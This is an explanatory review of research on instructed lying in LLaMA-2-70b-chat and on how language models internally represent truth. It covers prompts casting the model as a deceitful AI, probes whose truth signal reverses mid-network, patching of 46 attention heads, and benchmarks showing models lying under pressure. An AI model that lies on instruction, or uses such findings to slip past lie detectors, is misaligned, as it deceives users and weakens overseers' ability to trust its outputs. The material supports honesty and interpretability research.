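# Campbell, Ren and Guo's study of instructed lying in Llama 2, and the research on how language models represent truth

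## What did Campbell, Ren and Guo find when they told Llama 2 to lie?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a model gives a false answer, it may lack the fact, or the fact may be present in its internal computations while the output contradicts it. Someone who reads only the answer cannot tell which of these happened.

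Researchers distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model avoids statements it does not "believe", where belief usually means the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared chat models' answers under pressure to lie with their answers without that pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

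Richard Ren had come to the distinction earlier, in a much smaller setting. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (November 2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo told LLaMA-2-70b-chat, the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, to give wrong answers to easy true-false questions. They then searched the model for the place where the right answer turns into the wrong one. They also presented the work at SoLaR, a workshop at the NeurIPS 2023 machine-learning conference. Their public code repository, also called *Localizing Lying in Llama*, by jam3scampbell, has scripts for every step from filtering the statements to reproducing the figures.

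### Getting wrong answers on purpose

The statements came from a true-false dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which covers six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Campbell and colleagues wanted only statements that the 70-billion-parameter model could almost certainly classify correctly, so they first tested each one on the much smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat. They told it to answer truthfully and kept a statement only if the smaller model assigned the right answer a probability above 0.85.

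Each test prompt had three parts: a system prompt that set the model's role, a user prompt that asked whether a statement was true or false, and a prefix. The prefix was the start of the model's reply, which the researchers wrote so that the next token would be "True" or "False". They labelled the combinations in that order, so "2fii" means system prompt 2, user prompt f and prefix ii. System prompt 1 is the standard Llama 2 text about being helpful and honest. System prompt 2 casts the model as "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence", and most of the other lying prompts are one-line orders to answer inaccurately, deceptively or manipulatively.

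Without a prefix, the lying prompts seemed to work on true statements and fail on false ones. When told to lie about a true statement, the model tended to output "False" at once, but for a false statement it tended to begin with filler and output "True" only some words later. Measuring only the next token therefore missed many of the lies. With a prefix such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", the bias shrank, and the best lying prompts brought accuracy below 5% on both true and false statements. The best honest prompts scored above 95%.

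A score that low is the study's evidence that the model has the answer. A guessing or confused model would get about half the questions right. Random guessing would get 95 out of 100 wrong less than once in a billion billion attempts, so a model that does this must have information about which answers are right. Instructed lying here means that the model follows an instruction to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Ren and Agarwal's later benchmark uses a stricter definition, under which a lie also requires the intent that the listener believe it, which below-chance accuracy does not measure.

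System prompt 3 doesn't mention lying. It asks the model to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true, which is in principle the same task as lying. The model still mostly answered correctly, with 81% to 91% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the prefix. Because the prompt failed, the study doesn't test whether the parts of the model involved in lying are also involved in swapping labels without deceit.

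The lying prompts also worked poorly on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Campbell and colleagues don't explain why. Lack of knowledge can hardly be the reason for the 7B model, since that model had already answered every statement in the set correctly and confidently. Small size alone doesn't prevent a model from lying either. In *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, researchers later got 20 chat models to lie, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

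### Where the truth signal turns over

LLaMA-2-70b-chat processes text through 80 layers in sequence. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which move information between token positions, so the whole model has 5,120 heads. Each head outputs 128 numbers before the layer mixes the 64 outputs together. Campbell and colleagues probed and patched these per-head outputs.

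A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. For each head, the team fitted a logistic probe of the form

p(true) = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the head's 128-number output at the last token of the prompt, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is a truth direction: outputs that lie further along it count as "more true". They trained one set of probes on runs with an honest system prompt and another on runs with a lying one. The label was always whether the statement was in fact true, whatever the model answered. Then they tested each set on the other's runs.

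In the early and middle layers, many probes carried over well, with accuracy as high as 90%. After about layer 23, many did badly, with accuracy as low as 10%. Accuracy that far below the 50% expected from chance means that the information about truth is still there, but the probe reads it backwards. The weights show the same reversal. The cosine similarity between the honest and the lying w is high in the earlier layers, but in the later ones the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

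Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then, around layers 19 to 23, negates that estimate if it has been told to lie. They compare this with "overthinking", an earlier finding about models that copy wrong labels from examples.

The reversal is a solid observation, but the account is only one possible explanation, as the researchers note. The signal that flips could represent truth, intent, or the answer token the model is about to output. The set-up makes these hard to distinguish because a true statement goes with the answer "True" in an honest run and "False" in a lying run. A probe that detected only the upcoming answer would therefore score high on the kind of run it was trained on and very low on the other, and its weights would also reverse.

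Logit attribution narrows this down a little. It estimates how strongly each layer's attention output pushes directly towards or away from the correct answer token. Layers before 40 contribute little or nothing, layers 40 to 45 begin to contribute, and layers 45 to 75 contribute most. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly write out an answer that earlier layers have settled. Between layers 23 and 40, then, the signal has already reversed, but the heads are not yet writing the answer directly. This fits either a negated truth estimate or an answer that the model has already fixed and stores in some other form until the late layers convert it.

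### From five layers to 46 heads

Probes show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the team used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They first ran a statement with the honest system prompt and saved the head outputs. Then they ran the same statement with the lying system prompt and, at the last 25 token positions, replaced the outputs of selected heads with the saved honest ones. The question, statement and prefix were identical in both runs, so any effect had to come from the difference between the system prompts.

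They first patched blocks of five neighbouring layers. Patching layers 19 to 23 had the greatest effect, raising the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. When they patched fewer layers at a time, layer 19 stood out.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To narrow them down, Campbell and colleagues patched all 320, then measured accuracy again while leaving out one head at a time. They used 50 scientific-facts statements and one pair of prompts, honest 1fii and lying 2fii. Leaving out most heads changed nothing, but accuracy fell for 46 of them. These are the heads in the paper's headline result, and they make up 0.9% of all the heads in the model.

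Patching only the 46 heads worked better than patching all 320 in the five layers. On the full set of scientific facts, accuracy rose to 83% with the 46 heads, compared with 64% with all 320. Part of the reason is that patching some heads lowered accuracy, and the search had excluded those heads. The team also considers a simpler explanation, that copying so much indiscriminately may add noise.

This makes the 83% harder to interpret. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that an analysis can appear to show full recovery when it has found only half of the helpful components and omitted all the harmful ones. They also advise against using accuracy in exploratory searches, because it registers a head's effect only when that effect changes an answer. With 50 statements, one changed answer shifts accuracy by two percentage points, so a head could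 enter the group of 46 because of a single statement, while heads that contribute a little to every answer could be missed. The 46 heads are best treated as the result of one search, not as a count of the heads involved in lying.

Concept erasure also provides evidence for the five layers. It removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to tell true statements from false ones, and changes the rest as little as possible. Applying it to five layers at a time over the last 15 token positions left accuracy nearly unchanged in most of the network. The largest effects came at layers 19 to 23 and layers 25 to 29. Campbell, Guo and Ren (2023) count erasure in the abstract of the workshop version as a third independent method that points to the same five layers, though it does so less exclusively than the abstract implies.

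### How robust is the effect?

Campbell and colleagues describe the intervention on the 46 heads as working "robustly across many prompts and dataset splits". They tested it on 24 combinations of lying prompt and prefix, each with all six topics, which gives 144 results. Raw accuracies are hard to compare across these, since both the honest and the lying baselines move around. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between them that the patch closes:

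recovered share = (patched liar − liar) / (honest − liar)

For the scientific facts the team used to choose the heads, this gives (83.0 − 4.4) / (96.2 − 4.4), or about 86%. The table shows the same calculation for a few other cases from the paper.

| Lying prompt | Topic | Honest | Liar | Patched liar | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2fii | Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
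| 2fii | Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| 2fii | Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| 2fii | Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |
| 4fii | Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 29.5% | 28% |
| 4fiii | Companies | 98.4% | 7.0% | 77.5% | 77% |
| 6fiii | Scientific facts | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99% |

The best results came with system prompts 5, 6 and 8 and prefix iii, where all 18 patched scores are 88% or higher. The heads were chosen in a search over 50 statements on one topic that used neither those system prompts nor that prefix, so patching them works beyond the conditions of the search.

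The weak results are just as real. Of the 144 patched scores, 30 stay below 50%. Eighteen of the 144 belong to system prompt 3, which never produced lying to begin with, so the fairer count is 30 out of 126, nearly a quarter. Inventions and chemical elements account for 23 of the 30. On those topics the honest model often did worse too, and for elements the wording must be part of the reason, because its honest score is 64.7% with prefix ii and 89.2% with prefix iii. That excuse is not available for companies under prompt 4fii, where the honest model scores 98.4%, the liar 3.1%, and the patch closes little more than a quarter of the gap. Changing only the prefix, from ii to iii, brings the recovered share to 77%. (There is also a loose end in the tables: honest prompt 1fiii appears with two different sets of scores, 75.0% and 99.1% on cities for instance, and no explanation.)

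Campbell and colleagues treat a patched score above 50% as a significant recovery of honest performance. That threshold is low, because a patch that merely scrambled the model's answers would also raise a lying model's score from 4% to about 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem, in which a corrupted run leans heavily towards the wrong answer and so indiscriminate damage looks like improvement. The patch's score of 55% on cities under prompt 9fii therefore does not show that it restored honesty, and the 63% for all five layers is not far above what scrambling could produce. The case for the 46 heads rests on scores such as 83% and 98%, which are far above that level.

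The study's main experiment copies honest activations into a lying run, which tests whether the heads suffice to restore honest answers. Campbell and colleagues also patch in reverse, from the lying run into the honest one, which partly tests whether the model needs those heads. With lying prompt 2fii, reverse patching lowers accuracy on companies from 98.4% to 9.3%. With prompt 5fii, accuracy drops only to 95.3%, although patching the other way with the same prompt had closed 99% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda show how this can happen when a network has two routes to the same output and either is enough. Repairing one route then restores the behaviour, but breaking one leaves it intact. For prompt 5, at least, the honest answer does not seem to depend on these heads. The researchers did not try leaving the 46 heads alone and patching everything else.

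The probes read the last token position, but much of the relevant processing happens earlier in the text. When the team patched the 46 heads at the last position alone, accuracy on scientific facts reached only 8.8%, compared with 4.4% for the unpatched model told to lie. Patching the last ten positions gave 35.2%, the last fifteen 70.4% and the last twenty-five 83.0%. Probing and patching therefore agree on the layers, but correcting the reversal at the final token does not by itself explain the patch's effect. What the 46 heads do at the earlier positions is unknown.

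Campbell and colleagues report no test in which they patched 46 heads chosen at random from the same five layers, so we can't tell how much of the 83% is due to the particular heads they selected and how much to patching any 46 heads in layers 19 to 23. Studies of other behaviours have found that random heads can have a large effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which deals with models that follow misleading cues in a question, patching three selected heads reversed 17 of 76 biased answers, and patching three random heads from the same band of layers reversed 10. The difference can also be much larger. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) switched off heads in the small model GPT-2 during a copying task, and the five selected heads had about eight times the effect of random heads from the same layers. Huang also found that a common coding error,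 intervening after the layer has mixed its heads together, identifies entirely the wrong heads. The Llama study avoids that error by patching each head's output before the mixing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches at the same point and attributes an effect to a circuit only if the circuit has a larger effect than an equal number of random heads.

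## How does it compare with earlier evidence that models represent truth?

Campbell and colleagues built on earlier researchers' idea that a language model's activations carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the output doesn't reflect it. Critics had replied that probes for truth often detect something else that correlates with truth in the training data. The Llama 2 study reuses data and methods from this work, so some of the objections also apply to it. Its new contribution is a model that reliably gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.

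### A classifier on hidden states

The statements in the Llama 2 study come from a paper by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built most of their 6,084 sentences from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the number with one from another row makes it false. For the sentences about scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, which two people then checked.

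Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to a model, recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer, and trained a small neural network to label the sentence true or false from those activations alone. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% with LLaMA-2-7b. When asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7b was right about 54% of the time. For LLaMA-2-7b, the best results came from layer 16 of 32, while the last layer reached only 71%.

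In the main experiment the models only read sentences that the researchers supplied, so they told no lies, despite the paper's title. In a further test OPT-6.7b wrote 245 sentences, about half of them false, and the classifier labelled 56% to 64% correctly, depending on the layer. Tuning the classifier's threshold on some of the sentences raised its accuracy to between 65% and 71%. But the false sentences were mistakes, since nobody had asked the model to say anything false.

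Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the main objection within months, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the method on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on statements containing "not". The probes scored 81% to 83% on ordinary scientific statements, but only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated statements about companies and the original scientific statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

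A probe that measured how familiar a combination of words is would fail in the same way, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are a familiar combination with or without a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would also pass the original test, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". Better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth people already agree on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to statements with altered wording and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

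Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes these predictions nor acts on them. Likewise, the information a probe finds in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

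The Llama 2 study partly answers this second point, because patching shows that the outputs of certain heads affect the answer. It doesn't show that the truth direction within those outputs causes the effect, since patching copies a head's entire output. Concept erasure provides better evidence of that, because it targets only the truth information. The first objection still applies in full. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contains few negated sentences, and Campbell and colleagues added none, so they didn't test their probes on negation, where the earlier probes had failed.

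### Looking for truth without labels

A classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's needs labelled examples, so researchers can train it only where they know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

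Each question becomes a pair of texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Burns and colleagues record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally they train a linear probe p, which outputs the probability that a text is true, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

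L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which is true even for a useless probe that always outputs 0.5. The second term penalises such a probe, because that term is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping the values, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, gives 0.05 again. The loss therefore can't be used to tell which answer is true, and Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

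Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It reached about 62% with GPT-J, the only model tested that has the same general design as Llama.

An experiment by Burns and colleagues is the closest forerunner of instructed lying. They put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, expecting the models to imitate them. The wrong answers had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy changed little in the model's encoder, which reads the input, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the answers.

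This result resembles the one in Llama 2, where a truth signal survives in one part of the network and follows the output in another, but two details make it weaker evidence of that pattern. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the wrong answers misled it. Accuracy also stayed well above chance, at 70.9%, whereas the best lying prompts in the Llama 2 study pushed it below 5%. Burns and colleagues say they did not test CCS on lying because they knew of no suitable set-up, and they suggest it as a stress test for later work. Campbell and colleagues built such a set-up, but used probes trained on labelled data instead of CCS.

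Levinstein and Herrmann soon found a problem with CCS when they trained it on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the method cannot score below 50%. Most of the probes had learned to detect which statement contained the negation, even though the averaging step should have removed that difference.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the problem is general. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by giving p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A loss of zero is therefore no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. The proof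 shows only that such probes exist, and training might still favour probes that track truth.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest that CCS often finds something other than truth. They gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many training runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the film, and CCS learned to predict that opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was this clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

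Training on labels keeps the Llama 2 probes from learning a feature like "Banana", because a random word doesn't predict whether a statement is true, but they could still learn a feature that correlates with truth throughout the dataset. The experiment with Alice is also relevant to lying, because a system prompt that casts the model as a deceitful AI introduces a character too. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a simulated character believes.

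### A direction that changes the answer

In October 2023, a month before the Llama 2 study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, the most direct evidence for a truth direction up to that point. Campbell and colleagues don't cite it. Marks and Tegmark tried to answer the earlier objections with cleaner data. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and made negated versions of the statements about cities and words. They also assembled a control set of non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, to check whether a probe for truth was only detecting plausible text.

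Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average activation over true statements and subtracts the average over false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. If another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, that boundary may tilt to compensate, so its direction no longer matches the direction of truth, whereas the difference of means doesn't tilt this way.

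Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 92% accuracy under every method Marks and Tegmark used, which is hard to explain if the probes had learned something specific to numbers. Probes failed to transfer between some other kinds of statement. In LLaMA-13B, the directions separating true from false statements were roughly perpendicular for plain and negated statements about cities, and nearly opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark favor the explanation that the model represents truth alongside a second feature, which is positively correlated with truth in plain statements and negatively correlated with it in negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement should then cancel the second feature, and it did improve transfer.

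They also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. The prompt showed two translations, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a third for the model to judge. They added θ to the residual stream at the end of false statements, in a range of early-middle layers, and subtracted it for true ones. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-13B on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the altered statements as it normally treats statements of the opposite kind.

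| Training data for the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.68 | 0.59 |

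The 0.85 and 0.95 are impressive, especially since the direction came from statements about cities and was tested on statements about Spanish words. The last row is a problem because the difference-of-means direction from likely text scores 0.68 in one column, not far below the 0.77 for cities. Some of the effect may therefore come from making a statement seem more plausible. Marks and Tegmark describe the effect of the likely-text directions as much smaller than that of the truth directions, which is accurate for logistic regression. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

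Marks and Tegmark change how the model treats a statement without changing its instructions, so the result resembles an honest mistake. Campbell and colleagues instead change the effect of the instruction, by copying activations from an honest run on the same statement. Those activations may contain the answer to that statement, whereas Marks and Tegmark add the same vector for every statement, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. This makes *The Geometry of Truth* better evidence that a direction for something like truth exists, while the Llama 2 study is better evidence about where an instruction to lie takes effect.

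Marks and Tegmark excluded instructions to lie on purpose. They say in an appendix that a wrong answer to a prompt beginning "Answer this question incorrectly" reflects compliance, which they don't count as part of truth. Neither team combined the two methods, but doing so would test Campbell and colleagues' idea that the lying model negates a truth estimate. If it does, adding a truth vector to the model's activations for a false statement before layer 19 should switch the lie from "True" to "False".

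### From wrong examples to orders to lie

The Llama 2 study builds directly on *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), by Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt. They gave models prompts containing wrongly labeled examples, much like the misleading prefix Burns and colleagues used. As Campbell and colleagues describe the result, the models had a "critical" intermediate layer after which their internal representations of true and false answers diverged. Campbell and colleagues replaced the wrong examples with an explicit order to lie and looked for a similar layer. They therefore had reason to expect a change partway through the network, and finding one under a different kind of prompt makes both results more credible.

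Campbell, Ren and Guo also co-wrote *Representation Engineering* (2023), with Andy Zou as first author. The Llama 2 study takes its distinction between truthfulness and honesty from that paper. Zou and colleagues also found that prompting a model to think about a concept makes the concept easier to extract from its activations. They built a lie detector as well, which averages a probe's score across layers, according to *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Averaging would work badly for Campbell and colleagues' truth probes because the reversal would make scores from earlier and later layers partly cancel out.

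### How early is the truth signal?

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a context-invariant representation of truth, one that stays the same whatever the prompt asks for, "ought to be found in earlier layers". Earlier studies also give reason to look before the end of the network. Azaria and Mitchell got better results from the middle layer of LLaMA-2-7b than from the last, and the misleading prefix affected only the part of UnifiedQA nearest the output. Whether the early layers are better depends on what "context" includes, and the work on negation is also relevant to this question.

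Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. In their account, the model's activations represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not", while the other reverses when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements may use the direction that reverses, because both directions separate true from false in its training data. If both directions are present, researchers can find the stable one by training on both plain and negated statements.

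Bürger and colleagues examined a single layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models, concentrating on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement is ranked above every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

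The balance between the two directions follows the same course across layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips explains about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explains about a third, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for plain and negated statements pointed opposite ways in early layers, then became perpendicular, and eventually aligned.

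This weakens the suggestion that the early layers hold a truth signal that doesn't depend on context. In the Llama 2 study, the early probes carried over between honest and lying prompts. A probe for familiar combinations of words would do that too, because an order to lie doesn't change whether Paris and France go together. The reversal in Llama 2 happens at layers 19 to 23 of 80, which is 24% to 29% of the way through the network. Probes on Llama 3.1 still classify negated sentences backwards at layers 4 to 10 of 32, which is 13% to 31% of the way through. If representations develop at similar relative depths in the two models, Llama 2 might be negating something cruder than a truth estimate.

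Relative depth is only a rough guide across models of such different sizes. The prompts also differed, as Campbell and colleagues always asked Llama 2 whether the statement was true, while these tests gave Llama 3.1 only the statements. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to judge correctness changes the truth directions and can make factual probes transfer better, so the early Llama 2 probes may be better than the comparison implies.

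In Llama 3.1, the truth of harder statements, which involved arithmetic or counting through a list of cities, became readable much later in the network than the truth of simple facts. Campbell and colleagues used only easy statements. If a model had to lie about a sum, it might not yet have a truth estimate at the depth where the reversal occurs for easy facts. The reversal would then have to come later, or the model would have to produce the lie in some other way.

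The most promising place to look for a context-invariant signal is thus in the middle layers, after the model has processed "not" but before the instruction takes effect. The Llama 2 study can't show whether LLaMA-2-70b-chat has such layers. To find out, researchers would need to test whether a single probe can correctly classify both plain and negated statements under both honest and lying prompts.

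## Have later studies reproduced it?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original experiment, which copied honest activations into 46 heads of LLaMA-2-70b-chat and checked whether the lying model then answered honestly. Campbell and colleagues published their code, but the 83% figure still comes from only one team. Later researchers have instead looked for similar patterns, mostly in much smaller models. Their results can support the general claims that the truth signal reverses and that a few heads control the lie, but they can't confirm the role of these particular 46 heads.

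The closest study to a replication is *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, a 2024 workshop paper by Wannan Yang and György Buzsáki. They also used Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, keeping only statements that the model under study answered correctly, and their instruction to lie has the same wording as Campbell and colleagues' system prompt 6. LLaMA-2-70b-chat, one of the models they tested, again gave false answers when told to lie. A second team has thus reproduced the behaviour in the same model, but not the effect of the 46 heads.

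### Does the truth direction reverse in other models?

Yang and Buzsáki looked for the reversal using a difference of means, the method Marks and Tegmark had used to study truth. They computed it separately under the honest and lying prompts and compared the two vectors layer by layer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, activations first separate by instruction, at around layer 8 or 9. True and false statements separate at around layer 13 or 14. Almost immediately afterward, the lying vector starts to turn away from the honest one, and by about layer 19 the two point in opposite directions. Yang and Buzsáki describe the same three stages in models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families.

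In some small models, the two vectors didn't turn away from each other. Qwen-1.8b-chat never lied in response to the prompt, and its vectors stayed almost parallel through the last layer. Yang and Buzsáki conclude that progress through the third stage predicts whether a model is capable of deception. But the late vectors may simply reflect the answer the model is about to give, in which case they would stay parallel in any model that keeps answering honestly, even if it is capable of lying. Yang and Buzsáki also tested the small models with only one wording of the instruction to lie.

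Yang and Buzsáki's work on Llama-2-7b-chat offers a partial explanation for why Campbell and colleagues' lying prompts worked so poorly on that model. They found that the model did lie, but often wrote something like "\*wink wink\*" first, so a test of the first token missed the lie. Campbell and colleagues' prefixes should have prevented much of this, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

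Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tested the reversal far more thoroughly. (The first author is Zhuonan Yang, and Wannan Yang is a co-author.) They used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, and worded the order to lie in 156 ways. Their measure of rotation is the largest drop in cosine similarity between the honest and lying directions from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half:

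r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with i in the first half and j in the second

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity at layer i. An r of 0 means no rotation, and an r of 2 means that the directions go from identical to opposite. On average, r was 1.45 for lying and 1.03 for the six prompts under which the model failed to lie. The pattern was noisier in Olmo, which followed the lying prompts less reliably.

Since r measures the largest drop among many pairs of layers, even meaningless directions will have an r above zero. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed r each time. The table gives the results.

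| Task | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion on instruction | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Answering from another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Ordinary wrong answers (hallucination) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The result for lying is clear, but the second and fourth rows are hard to reconcile with the paper's main text. Yang and colleagues say that rotation occurs when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, but shuffled labels gave drops just as large. They included hallucination as a case where no rotation should occur, but it met the test for rotation. They argue that a single direction describes hallucinated answers poorly, which makes the cosine hard to interpret for those answers.

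The third row comes from a task in which Alice and Bob face each other across a table. A plant stands on Alice's left, and the model has to say on which side Bob sees it. The direction that separates "left" from "right" reverses across the layers much as the truth direction does, although the task involves no lying. The reversal therefore also appears in newer models, but it isn't specific to lying.

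### A flip that is harder to interpret

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a flip, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Long, Fu and colleagues showed the models each statement under a truthful, a neutral and a deceptive prompt. Their statements include negations and pairs joined by "and" or "or", which Campbell and colleagues didn't test. They trained separate probes for each prompt to predict the model's "True" or "False" answer, and the probes were most accurate at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

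A probe like this, trained only on lying runs, can't separate the model's answer from the truth. Suppose w · x + b is positive when a statement is true and negative when it is false, where x is the activation. A model that always lies answers "True" exactly when the statement is false, so −(w · x + b) is positive whenever it answers "True". Training finds the sign that fits the labels, so the accuracy is the same whether the activations represent the truth, the coming answer or both. Campbell and colleagues' transfer test is more informative because it keeps the probe fixed and changes the instruction, which exposes the change of sign.

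Long and colleagues argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the answer under all three prompts, and they conclude that the factual signal survives the deceptive prompt. But they trained a new probe for each prompt, so the accuracy scores don't show that the boundary is the same across prompts.

Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the deceptive prompt move sharply away from those under the truthful prompt between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages stay close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The shift also appears on messier statements from open-domain datasets, where simpler plots of the activations show no separation between true and false. However, each average covers true and false statements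 together, so most of the difference between them cancels out. The shift is therefore good evidence of where the instruction changes the model's state, but weak evidence that a truth signal reverses. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests.

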